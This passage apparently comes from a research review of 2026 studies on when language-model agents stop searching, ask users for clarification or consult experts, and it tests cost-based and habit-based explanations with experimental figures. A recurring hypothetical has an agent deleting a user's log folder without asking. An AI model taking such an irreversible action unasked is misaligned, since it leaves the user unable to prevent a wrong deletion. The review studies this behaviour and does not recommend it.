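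Long searches that fail are better evidence for this view, because an agent with a high implicit cost of searching would presumably search less. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) describes a run in which the model GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a place that borders a neighboring country. It settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, interpreted all the other clues to fit, and gave a wrong answer after 38 searches. Across the agents in that study, runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones. In roughly half or more of the failed runs, the agent never retrieved a document with the evidence it needed. Hard questions lead to long searches whatever the cause of failure, but these agents were clearly willing to keep searching and lacked a reason to search somewhere else.

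The first evidence an agent finds may determine where it looks next. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in small artificial worlds made of short documents. The order of the initial evidence affected the final answer more when agents searched for themselves than when they received all the evidence at once. A searching agent can follow an early hypothesis and miss evidence that contradicts it. But the searching agents also had to spend effort on each document and might not have seen all of them, so early hypotheses may not be the only cause of the difference.

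### Low expectations that are correct

An agent that expects little from another search may be right, because it might not make good use of what it finds. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports how often four models used evidence for the right answer after a search had returned it. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. The rates ranged from 25% for GLM-5.1 to 32% for DeepSeek v3.2. The models mostly kept searching for support for their own hypotheses instead of following up what they had retrieved.

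If an agent uses only one useful result in three, a search worth 0.06 to a careful reader is worth about 0.02 to the agent. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this lower value, because it assumes that the agent learns properly from the information. An agent that judges its own reading realistically would therefore stop earlier than a better reader should. Teaching it to expect more from each search would make it search longer without much benefit.

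Agents may also choose poor evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had people and language models play a game with four buttons. Each press showed red or green. One button showed red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time, and the player had to identify the unusual one. Each game allowed between 2 and 15 presses, and some buttons were temporarily unavailable. The best strategy was to press whichever available button was most likely to be the unusual one, and to name the most likely button at the end. This strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded in about 61%, as did the best models.

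The researchers split each player's shortfall from the best possible success rate into two parts. They calculated how often the player would have succeeded if it had drawn the best conclusion from the presses it made. The *sampling loss* is how far this rate falls below the best possible one, and it measures how poorly the player chose its evidence. The rest of the shortfall is the *inference loss*, which measures how poorly the player interpreted that evidence.

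Extended reasoning improved how models interpreted evidence more than how they chose it. In the eight models that Guiomar and colleagues tested both with and without it, extended reasoning cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points and sampling loss by 3.0. Several reasoning models interpreted the evidence at least as well as people did. But in all 36 combinations of model and setting, the models chose their evidence less well than people, and the difference was significant in 35. Too little reasoning doesn't explain this gap, at least in gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers looked at how that model divided its reasoning, they found that it wrote more when choosing a button to press than when giving its final answer.

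The game fixed the number of presses and charged nothing for them, so these results show which evidence the models sought, not when they would stop. They still matter for early stops because the value of continuing depends on what the agent would do next. Another press is worth little if the agent is going to press an uninformative button. Guiomar and colleagues didn't ask the models how useful they expected each press to be, so the results don't show whether the models were aware of this weakness.

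### Supplying the right probabilities

If an agent stops at the wrong time because its estimates are wrong, better estimates should improve its decisions. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested this in *Calibrate-Then-Act* by adding probabilities to the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model that can reason at length before it answers.

The simplest task involved three boxes, one of which held a prize worth 1. The model could guess a box, which ended the game, or first check whether a particular box held the prize. Each check multiplied the eventual reward by a known factor between 0 and 1. In one game, the boxes had probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, and the factor was 0.2. Guessing the most likely box immediately was worth 0.68 on average. Checking it first was worth 0.68 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.19, where 0.875 is the chance of guessing right after finding that box empty. The model made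 this calculation and guessed without checking.

| What the model had | Games in which it followed the optimal strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither probabilities nor extended reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| Extended reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |
| Both | 94% | 0.625 |

The 94% figure is good evidence that even a small model can weigh the cost of information against its value when it has the right numbers. The contrast with 23% is less informative, because the model had no way to learn the probabilities when the researchers withheld them and could match the optimal strategy only by luck. The probabilities were also not enough by themselves, since without extended reasoning the model in the same example checked the least likely box first, then the most likely, and only then guessed.

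The other two tasks were more realistic. In one, the model answered questions about obscure facts, from memory or after retrieving a document. Retrieval multiplied the reward by between 0.1 and 0.65. The model was right 23% of the time from memory and 58% with retrieval. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 62 percentage points on average, and most of that gap must have been overconfidence because accuracy was so low. Ding and colleagues used a separate set of questions to convert each stated confidence into a realistic one, which cut the gap to 3 points.

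With the corrected estimates in its prompt, the model retrieved documents more often when the reward penalty for retrieval was small and less often when it was large. Overall, it retrieved documents for 65% of questions instead of 61%, and its average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293, a small gain for such a large correction. The original model's behavior also doesn't fit its stated confidence. If nearly all of the gap was overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged about 84%. A model that really was 84% sure would never retrieve a document here, since retrieval reduced the reward to 65% at most. The confidence a model states when asked may therefore not be the belief that guides its actions.

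In the third task, the model had to write code to load a data file without knowing its format. The file's name contained hints, such as "tsv", which meant that the columns were probably separated by tabs. The model could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code and see whether it worked. Each test and each run reduced the reward.

Ding and colleagues trained one version of the model by reinforcement learning on 1,400 of these tasks. The training data contained everything the model needed to learn what the file names implied, and the reward reflected the cost of each step. The trained model still always ran at least one test before first running the code, even when a test cost twice as much as running the code. The researchers then trained a small separate program to predict a file's format from its name, and gave the model the program's probabilities during and after training.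 This version changed the order of its steps according to the costs, and its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the version trained without the probabilities. The improvement was significant when running the code cost the same as a test or less, but not when it cost more.

Reinforcement learning alone improved on the 0.229 that the untrained model earned, but the model learned a fixed routine instead of the probabilities it needed to judge when to depart from that routine. Ding and colleagues suspect that question-answering has a similar problem, because a model trained for a long time on factual questions is more likely to memorize the facts than to learn how much it knows.

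The benefit also depended on the probabilities themselves, not just on a prompt that mentioned probabilities and encouraged the model to calculate. The reward fell to 0.251 when the researchers gave every format equal probability, and to 0.203 when they gave the model 95% confidence in wrong formats.

These experiments show that the model uses good estimates when it gets them, but not that bad estimates caused its original mistakes. Suppose the log-folder agent never compares costs and benefits, and acts on any instruction it can carry out. A developer then adds a line to the prompt saying that the chosen folder has an 80% chance of being right and that asking a question costs 0.05. The agent now has two numbers, so it compares them and asks. Supplying the estimates fixed the behavior, although the agent had no bad estimates before.

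Ding and colleagues found signs of this in the question-answering task. Without the extra estimates, the model often answered if it had a plausible candidate and retrieved a document otherwise. Its output sometimes included its confidence or the cost of retrieval, but rarely a comparison of the two.

The model also sometimes gathered too much evidence, which this view doesn't predict. Without extended reasoning, it retrieved documents for 98% of the questions, and on the file task it ran tests that weren't worth their cost. An agent with poor estimates may gather too much evidence as easily as too little.

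### Learning to recognize when the evidence is enough

A developer can also train a model to judge whether it has enough information. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) did this in *CaRT*, using simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. They found points where the answer to one question raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, then replaced that question with a less useful one that kept the chance below 30%. The two conversations were otherwise identical, but the right decision was to stop in the original and continue in the altered version. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on many such pairs, along with written explanations of each decision.

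Before this training, the model rarely chose to stop, however much the patient had revealed. Ordinary training on examples of good and bad stopping points taught it a crude rule of becoming more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer. The paired conversations made that rule useless because both conversations in a pair were the same length. After training on them, the model was most likely to stop just after the patient had supplied the decisive fact. It also did better than a policy of always asking the same number of questions, even on skin conditions, which were not in its training. The untrained model and the one with ordinary training both did worse than that policy there.

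This is evidence that recognizing sufficient evidence is a separate skill, which a model can lack even if it is willing to ask. It is weaker evidence about why models stop early, because the untrained model stopped too late. The training also rewarded the right decision directly, so it could have changed the model's estimates or taught it a better rule for stopping.

The researchers also trained some versions of the model to predict the chance of a correct diagnosis before deciding. This slightly improved simpler kinds of training but did not significantly improve the full method. They think the written explanations already served as a confidence estimate. The model may instead have learned to spot decisive facts without estimating any probability.

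### Calculating the value of each question

The most direct remedy is to calculate what a question is worth and ask it only if that value exceeds the cost. In Dong and colleagues' method, described earlier, a language model estimates the probabilities and predicts the user's possible replies, and a fixed rule then determines whether to ask. They compared this method with simpler strategies, such as asking a set number of questions or asking until the model reached a certain confidence, and tuned each strategy to suit the task. Their method did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a guessing game with a cost of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, while the best alternative scored 3.65. Telling the model to ask questions when it needed to was less effective.

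In the same game, one alternative did better than the method at each of the two highest costs. When each question cost 0.20, the method lost 0.96 on average, while an agent that asked nothing would have broken even. An agent with correct estimates can't lose on average under this rule, because it pays for a question only when it expects to gain more than the question costs. The model must therefore have overestimated the value of its questions, whereas the proposed explanation for early stops is that agents underestimate it.

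*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to assistants that face vague requests. Its method, REVOIR, generates several weighted guesses about what the user wants. It then simulates the user's answers and estimates how much they would improve the assistant's next action. In one experiment, a simulated household robot prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An assistant that other researchers had trained for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

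REVOIR asked fewer questions than that assistant, so its advantage can't have come from preventing early stops. It probably came from asking more useful questions and making better use of the replies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested what happens when users can correct an answer with little effort, which makes asking beforehand less valuable. With the small model they used for this comparison, REVOIR relied more on corrections and needed less user input overall, while the other methods needed more.

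Like Dong and colleagues' rule, REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can also stop too soon when pieces of evidence help only in combination. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is "tractable but myopic".

The success of these methods is even weaker evidence about the original fault than the results with supplied probabilities, because here a program makes the final decision instead of the model. Suppose three agents would delete a log folder without asking. One sets the cost of a question at 0.25, another is 97% sure that deleting is right, and the third never compares the benefit of asking with its cost. A program that puts the probability that deleting is right at 0.8, sets the cost at 0.05 and asks whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost will make all three ask. To learn whether beliefs were at fault, an experimenter would have to correct only the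 beliefs and let the agent decide.

On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR's competitors that reasoned in the ordinary way asked for very little clarification, which made their answers less accurate. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini above its low setting, the model asked very few questions, and its accuracy improved little and unevenly. If the models were only miscalculating what questions are worth, more reasoning should have helped correct the error. The researchers suggest that the models spend the extra reasoning on composing a better answer, without considering whether to ask. If so, the models ask too little because they never estimate a question's value, not because they estimate it too low.

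## The view that agents make no stable trade-off at all

If a model never estimates what a question is worth, something else must determine when it stops. It could be the wording of the prompt, a deadline, or a routine from training, such as following every failed search with another. The log-folder agent might delete at once when told to "delete the old logs" but ask first when told to "remove the old logs". No fixed cost or belief would explain this difference, because the two instructions are equally unclear and a wrong deletion does the same harm in both cases.

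If this view is right, irrelevant changes should affect an agent's behavior, while changes in the payoffs should have little effect or the wrong effect. Two sets of experiments from late 2026 found both patterns.

### Consulting an expert at a certain loss

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer a question itself or pass it to an expert. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, whoever gave it. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed fee (0, 0.1 or 0.2 points) and a waiting cost (six levels from 0 to 1.5 points), which made 54 combinations.

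The researchers measured each model's confidence separately, with no expert on offer, and adjusted it to match how often the model was right. If a model is right with probability z, the expert is right with probability a, and the total charge is c, consulting gives the higher expected score when

z < a − c.

With an 80% accurate expert and a charge of 0.1, a model should consult whenever it is less than 70% sure.

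At the highest waiting cost, consulting is a *dominated option*, meaning that it scores lower than answering directly, whether or not the model's own answer is right. Consulting leaves the model with −0.5 points at best, even when the expert is right, while answering wrongly on its own leaves it with 0. All seven models still consulted, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%. This result doesn't depend on the confidence estimates, because consulting is the worse choice at any level of confidence.

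Taken alone, the finding could reflect a large preference for asking, which is a negative implicit cost. A model's best guess among four options has at least a 25% chance of being right, while asking the best expert scores 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55 on average, so asking would have to be worth at least 0.8 points in itself. But a model with that preference would ask about every question when help was free, and You et al. had selected only models that consulted a free, 80% accurate expert on 5% to 95% of questions. The preference would therefore have to vary from one question to another.

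Even a preference that varies by question can't explain how the models responded to a price. The table compares their responses with those that would have maximized their expected score.

| Change in the terms | Best response (percentage points) | Actual response of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | 10.1 to 15.6 less asking | From 0.6 less to 14.4 more |
| Accuracy of a free expert rises from 60% to 95% | 42.0 to 72.4 more asking | From 4.3 less to 5.6 more |
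| Prompt adds that a free expert replies after 0 seconds | No change | 0.7 to 23.0 more in five of the seven |

In four of the seven models, the first small cost raised the rate of asking by at least 12 points. In six, asking was more common at the highest cost than at zero.

The same argument that makes NIAC necessary shows why no fixed cost or liking fits this. Let q₀ and q₁ be the shares of questions on which a model asks at waiting costs of 0 and 0.1. Let V₀ and V₁ be the total value of those two patterns of choice to the model before it pays for waiting, including points, hidden costs and any liking for asking. If each pattern is the best one at its own price, then

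V₀ ≥ V₁ and V₁ − 0.1q₁ ≥ V₀ − 0.1q₀.

Adding the two inequalities cancels V₀ and V₁ and leaves q₀ ≥ q₁, so a model that optimizes any stable objective can't ask more at the higher price. This holds even if the model's beliefs are false, as long as they are the same at both prices.

The rise may occur simply because extra words about the expert steer a model toward the expert, as the effect of mentioning a delay of 0 seconds suggests. A belief about the expert's quality could explain the rise only if the price changed that belief. A model might assume that an expert who charges is better than one who doesn't, just as shoppers sometimes treat a high price as a sign of quality. But then the models should also have asked much more when the prompt told them that the expert was more accurate, and they didn't.

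Arithmetic is part of the problem. In a separate test without knowledge questions, all seven models could almost always tell which of two numbers was larger, but when they had to choose the better action from the accuracies and the cost, they were right only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. With both expected scores in the prompt, they were right 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. But arithmetic isn't the whole problem, because when You and colleagues added the expected score from consulting to the original task, the first small cost still increased asking in every model, by 0.7 to 12.0 points.

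The models did ask the expert more often when they were less confident. With no waiting cost, they asked on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on at most 52.0% in their most confident tenth. They may have been weighing their confidence against the expert's accuracy and price, but the way the experiment recorded choices could produce the same pattern without any such comparison. Digits 1 to 4 stood for the answers and 5 for the expert, and a model counted as asking if 5 was more probable than each of the other digits. Suppose 5 always has a probability of 30%. A model that puts the other 70% on one answer will give that answer, but a model that spreads it evenly puts only 17.5% on each answer and so asks the expert.

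The researchers used *activation patching*, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They ran the same question under two conditions, such as with and without a cost. If the copied state moves the model toward the behavior of the run it came from, that part of the state carries the condition's influence. In 18 of 36 comparisons across three models, copying in both directions moved the model's leaning as predicted. In two of the models, copying the state at the position of the cost number reproduced the effect of introducing a cost. The effect of describing a cost as a wait appeared only at the end of the prompt, where the model responds. These results show that the cost and its wording influence the decision, but they can't rule out a real cost-benefit calculation, which would also pass through the model's internal states.

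You et al. also tested 46 models from nine developers, with an 80% accurate expert and no fixed fee. At the highest waiting cost, 28 of them clearly asked on more than 5% of questions, and 16 on more than half. The models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, but these totals don't show whether either is among the 28 or the 16. The fault is therefore common, but 18 models showed no clear sign of it.

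### Searching a source that has failed

Unlike a one-time consultation, a search requires the agent to decide after every result whether to continue. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when a search tool stops working without reporting an error. The agents answered questions that required combining two facts, using a collection of ten paragraphs and at most eight actions. When the tool failed, the software replaced each result with a paragraph from a different question. The tool failed throughout some runs and recovered after one, two or three results in others. In other runs, it started failing later or never failed.

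At each step, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the latest result was useful, so that the question couldn't affect the real run. The agents called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. All but one of the models also recognized a relevant paragraph at least 77% of the time when it first appeared, so they weren't calling everything useless.

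The agents rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions, and they mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right.

To test whether the agents believed that another search would help, Zhang and colleagues asked three of them, again on a copy, how likely they were to succeed by continuing and by answering at once. The estimates erred in different directions, and the agents often ignored them anyway. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. If the estimates reflect what the agents believed, wrong beliefs don't explain the behavior. But Ding and colleagues' retrieval task suggested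 that the confidence a model states may not be the belief that guides it.

The basic prompt may also explain this behavior, since it mentioned no limit on actions, no price for a search and no penalty for failing to answer. An agent that believes it can search forever for free has little reason to stop, however poor the results. The researchers therefore needed a way to find out why an agent stops when it does.

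### The time-matched contrast

The *time-matched contrast* compares runs at the same step to test whether useless results make agents more likely to stop. Without this matching, an agent that only becomes more likely to stop as time passes would seem to respond to the evidence. It would stop more often after five useless results than after two because the fifth comes later.

Suppose two runs have each returned five results. In the first, the agent judged all five useless. In the other, it judged the second result useful and the last three useless. The contrast is the probability that the agent answers in the first kind of run minus the probability that it answers in the other kind.

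| What makes the agent answer | After five useless results | After a useful result, then three useless ones | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has seen five results | Answers | Answers | 0 |
| It has seen five useless results in a row | Continues until the fifth, then answers | Continues | +1 |
| It has found something useful | Continues | Answers | −1 |

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison after three, four, five and six results and averaged the differences. They left out the last action, when every agent has a reason to answer. The averages are less extreme than the figures in the table because a rule of five can't take effect after three or four results. A simulated agent with that rule scored +0.38, and those that stopped at a fixed time scored zero.

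For the four open-weight models, the contrast ranged from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative value can be sensible, since an agent that has found something useful may be ready to answer. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of an earlier useful result from the effect of the current run of useless ones. In the three smaller models, each further useless result lowered the probability of answering by about 0.01 to 0.02, so useless results didn't make them any readier to stop.

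### Deadlines, prices and rules

The next experiments used prompts that gave the agents information they might have been missing. One version stated the limit of eight actions, counted down the actions left and warned that a missing answer counted as wrong. With this prompt, when a source was failing, the three smaller models gave between 51% and 79% of their answers at the last possible action. When the limit rose to sixteen actions, they typically answered at the sixteenth, roughly doubling their searches without succeeding more often.

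Waiting for the deadline isn't necessarily a mistake, since, as Zhang and colleagues recognize, it doesn't reduce success when calls are free. An agent might wait because its information cost is zero or because it is merely following a countdown.

The version that deducts points for gathering evidence separates these two explanations better. Each search or lookup loses the agent 0.05 points, and a right answer earns 1. After five useless results, an agent that waits for the last action makes two more searches and loses 0.10 points. This is worthwhile only if the searches raise the chance of a right answer by at least ten percentage points. The smaller models still waited for the deadline. A very optimistic agent might also wait, but these models hardly changed their behavior when the deduction was introduced.

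The price had a much stronger effect on when Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped. It now answered 98.5% of the questions whose source never worked, and its average success rose from 52% to 66%, though fewer formatting errors may account for part of this gain. But the evidence had little influence on when it stopped, since at any given step it was about as likely to answer after a long series of failures as after a short one.

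Another prompt gave the agent a rule to stop searching and answer from memory after five useless results in a row. An agent can follow this rule by counting, without estimating a probability or a cost. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed it, the first two with contrasts of +0.09 and +0.08. The other two models often answered early regardless of their judgments. Writing the agent's own running count into the conversation and asking it to weigh continuing against answering didn't help the three smaller models, whose contrasts stayed between −0.14 and −0.24.

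These failures are better evidence for the third view than the behavior under the basic prompt is. A developer can correct an agent's costs and beliefs, but the agent still has to act on them. An agent that judges each result correctly, sees the count and has a written rule, but still doesn't stop at five, is failing to act on what it has been given.

Zhang and colleagues then had the surrounding software apply the rule. After five consecutive results that the agent judged useless, the software removed every action except answering. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and doubling the limit on actions no longer changed when the agents stopped. The contrasts rose to between +0.33 and +0.40, but only because the rule itself makes agents stop after a run of useless results.

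The rule's success also depended on how sources failed in this experiment. A source that recovered did so after at most three bad results, so five in a row meant that it wouldn't recover. When the researchers tried sources that recovered after five, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41% to 20%. A simple program that counted shared words between the question and the result worked about as well as the agents' own judgments, so the improvement came from having a reliable signal trigger an action, and that signal didn't need to come from the agent.

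You and colleagues obtained a similar improvement for consultations. They saved each model's answers to trivia questions and those of an expert model, then let a program choose between them by expected score. The program earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models did when they chose for themselves when to ask. Using a single accuracy figure for each model worked about as well as using its confidence in each answer. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, also move the decision outside the agent. Before the agent starts work, their program decides how many tools to give it. In a test on retail customer service, the program gave the agent 4.4 tools on average instead of 7, with about the same success.

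### The gap between judgment and action

A similar gap appears when agents decide whether to use a tool at all. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small models a calculator for arithmetic problems and a search tool for factual questions. They defined a tool as necessary for a given problem or question if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. The models' decisions about whether to call the tool disagreed with this standard on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

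Under this strict standard, a model that is right nine times out of ten without the tool still counts as needing it. But skipping a call is the better choice if avoiding it is worth more than a tenth of a right answer, so some of the skipped calls may have been reasonable.

To test whether the models' internal states contained information about when a tool was needed, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the need from those states. A separate probe predicted whether the model would call the tool. In most of the mismatches they traced, the first probe was right about the need, but the model didn't act accordingly. When software forced or blocked tool calls based on the first probe's predictions, mismatches for Qwen3-8B on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

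Calling this a gap between knowing and doing may overstate what the models know. The probe learned from the correct labels, so it could pick up any internal sign of difficulty, such as the length of a sum. A model can represent the length of a sum without treating it as a reason to use a calculator.

An implicit cost could also produce a gap of this kind, since an agent could know that a search would help and still skip it to avoid the cost. But Cheng and colleagues found errors in both directions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of arithmetic problems and skipped it when necessary on 3.5%. On factual questions, it searched unnecessarily on 13.2% and skipped a necessary search on 17.9%. Unless the model misjudged its own abilities much more often than the probe suggests, a high cost can explain only the skipped searches, and a preference for searching can explain only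 the unnecessary ones.

Larger models show a gap too. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which tools a task required, then observed which tools they used to do it. On tasks that required none, GPT-5.5 correctly named no tools 68% of the time, but used none only 33% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, the figures were 45% and 14%. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern, naming no tools 24% of the time and using none 46% of the time.

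The tasks didn't penalize tool use, so an unnecessary call may have been harmless. An agent could believe it didn't need a tool and still use one to check its answer. These figures show that a model's statement about what it needs is a poor guide to its behavior, but not that the behavior was irrational.

### Too much asking and too little

The models tested by You and colleagues asked for help too often, and those tested by Zhang and colleagues mostly searched for too long. An agent with a positive implicit cost should instead ask too rarely and stop searching too early. These results are therefore strong evidence that language models don't carry a single positive cost from task to task.

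An agent could still have separate costs for different ways of gathering information. Developers may have taught a model to avoid interrupting people but not to avoid calling a search tool. Such a model could search a broken source until its budget ran out and still delete a log folder without asking the user. We can't tell from an agent's excessive searching in one setting why it acts too early in another.

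Some of Zhang and colleagues' agents stopped too early when the prompt or settings changed. When told it could also answer from its own knowledge, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result, in runs where the source would have recovered after three failures. Extended reasoning had a similar effect on Qwen3-32B. It raised the share of questions the model answered from 11% to 97% when the source never worked, which was an improvement. But when the source would have recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before the source could recover. These are the clearest examples here of early stops that ignore the evidence, though a change in the model's estimate of its memory's value could also contribute.

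There is evidence that coding agents ask too little in more realistic work. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that leading agents score 75% to 89% when they have all the information they need, but 4% to 24% when they have to notice for themselves that something is missing. An agent that doesn't notice a gap sees no value in asking about it, so this drop is at least as consistent with agents expecting little from asking as it is with habit.

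Results in this setting also depend on the prompt. Scale Labs had let agents skip questions they could resolve from the existing code, then changed the prompt to say that even implicit answers in the code weren't good enough. Claude Code then did 22% better on a measure that counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, while OpenAI's Codex didn't improve because it already asked about as often as it could. The new prompt made guessing less acceptable, so an agent that weighs consequences should ask more. A response to new wording is evidence of habit only when the consequences stay the same, as with the mention of a 0-second wait.

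### Noise, size and reasoning

A defender of implicit costs can reply that exact tests are too strict, because an agent that usually weighs costs correctly but makes random errors will sometimes choose a dominated option. In the choice model from the beads studies, an agent with two options takes the worse one less than half the time. Such noise could explain a model that asks on 20.8% of questions when asking guarantees a loss, but not one that does so on 94.1%. Noise could also explain why an agent responds only weakly to the price of asking, but not why it asks more as the price rises, since even a noisy agent should ask less often when asking becomes less attractive.

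The size of the models is a stronger objection. The seven in the main consultation experiment had at most 32 billion parameters, and You and colleagues turned off extended reasoning and read each decision from the first character of the response. Each model therefore had to combine an accuracy, a fee, a waiting cost and its own confidence without writing anything down. Ding and colleagues' small model, by contrast, nearly always chose well once it had both the probabilities and room to reason. The consultation results may therefore describe a model's immediate reaction better than an agent's considered choice. Fine-tuning on similar problems also greatly reduced the points that models lost through poor choices. But Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which even leading models didn't reliably carry out the cheapest adequate plan as tasks became more complex or tool prices changed.

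Claude Sonnet 5 is the best counterexample in the search experiments because it was the only agent without special instructions whose stopping partly followed the evidence. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the source had failed from the start than if it had failed only from the third result on, with a margin of error from 5 to 18 points. However, the test covered only 100 questions, and the enforced rule still raised the model's success on a source that never worked from 40% to 51%. Without the rule, the model had used up all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule took effect. Because searches had no price, the result shows some sensitivity to evidence but can't establish whether the model weighs evidence against a cost.

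## Experiments that tell the three explanations apart

To test whether an agent such as Claude Sonnet 5 weighs evidence against a cost, an experimenter must know the value of another search, set its price, and then vary the price and the stakes.

### What the missing information was worth

Researchers often count the questions an agent failed to ask without checking whether the answers would have helped. They could check by running the same task with and without giving the agent the missing information up front. The difference in success shows how much the information was worth to that agent, given how well it uses what it learns.

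Gulati and colleagues did this with 84 incomplete instructions from three benchmarks. They switched off the agents' tool for asking questions and had a simulated user volunteer the missing detail at a set point in the run. In other runs, the agent had the detail from the start or never received it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing detail | Never told | Told at 90% of the run | Told at 50% | Told at 10% | Told at the start |
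|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (software tools), the goal | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, which data to use | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, a rule to follow | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (code repair), the goal | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work), the goal | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal was worth 0.38 of a success 10% of the way through a run, but only 0.04 halfway through. If a question costs 0.1 of a success, an agent should ask about the goal at the 10% mark but not at the midpoint. Learning the missing rule was worth nothing even at the start, so an agent that didn't ask about it made no mistake.

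On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at the 90% mark still did much better than agents that never learned it. This doesn't support the claim in Gulati and colleagues' abstract that waiting past the midpoint is worse than never asking. The estimates are also noisy. When the missing detail was background knowledge, agents on this benchmark did slightly worse with it from the start (0.67) than without it (0.75).

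In separate sessions on TheAgentCompany, the agents could ask questions themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On this benchmark, knowing the goal from the start added only 0.08 and learning it later added nothing measurable, so Gemini may have lost very little by never asking, even though it looks like an extreme case of stopping early.

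An agent can also pass up information that costs nothing. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents navigate grid maps on which they could see only the squares they had visited. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had two routes of equal length and avoided the one through unseen squares, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to keep exploring on its way to a goal. Both models completed every map. Claude's choice would suggest a hidden cost only if the unseen squares might have held something useful, which may not be the case once an agent has found where it has to go.

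### Varying the stakes and the price

Once the experimenter knows the true value of the information, the next step is to find the highest price the agent will pay for it. Let s be the stakes and v the gain that the agent expects from a reply when the stakes are 1. Let P be the stated price of asking and k the agent's implicit information cost, both in the same points as the stakes. The agent asks when

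s × v > P + k,

so the highest price it accepts is

P* = v × s − k.

This is a straight line in the stakes. Its slope is the value the agent puts on the reply, and its intercept is minus the implicit cost. Suppose the reply's true value is 0.2, for example because the agent is 80% sure it has the right log folder and the user's reply would remove the doubt.

| Agent | Highest price at stakes of 10 | At stakes of 20 | Prediction for stakes of 40 |
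|---|---|---|---|
| Correct belief, no implicit cost | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Correct belief, implicit cost of 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Expects half the true value, no implicit cost | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Expects half the true value, implicit cost of 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

An agent that accepts prices up to 1.5 at stakes of 10 and up to 3.5 at stakes of 20 has a slope of (3.5 − 1.5)/10 = 0.2, which is the true value. At stakes of 10 the reply is worth 2 to it, but it will pay only 1.5, so its implicit cost is 0.5. An agent that accepts prices up to 1 and 2 at the same stakes has a slope of 0.1 and an intercept of zero, so it has no implicit cost but values the reply at half its true worth.

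One level of stakes can't separate these explanations. An agent that pays up to 1 at stakes of 10 might expect half the true value of 2, or it might expect the full value and have an implicit cost of 1. Two levels are enough to draw the line, but testing it takes a third, because a line fits any two points. An agent with no stable trade-off would probably miss the line's prediction for stakes of 40, or have no highest price because it asks more as the price rises.

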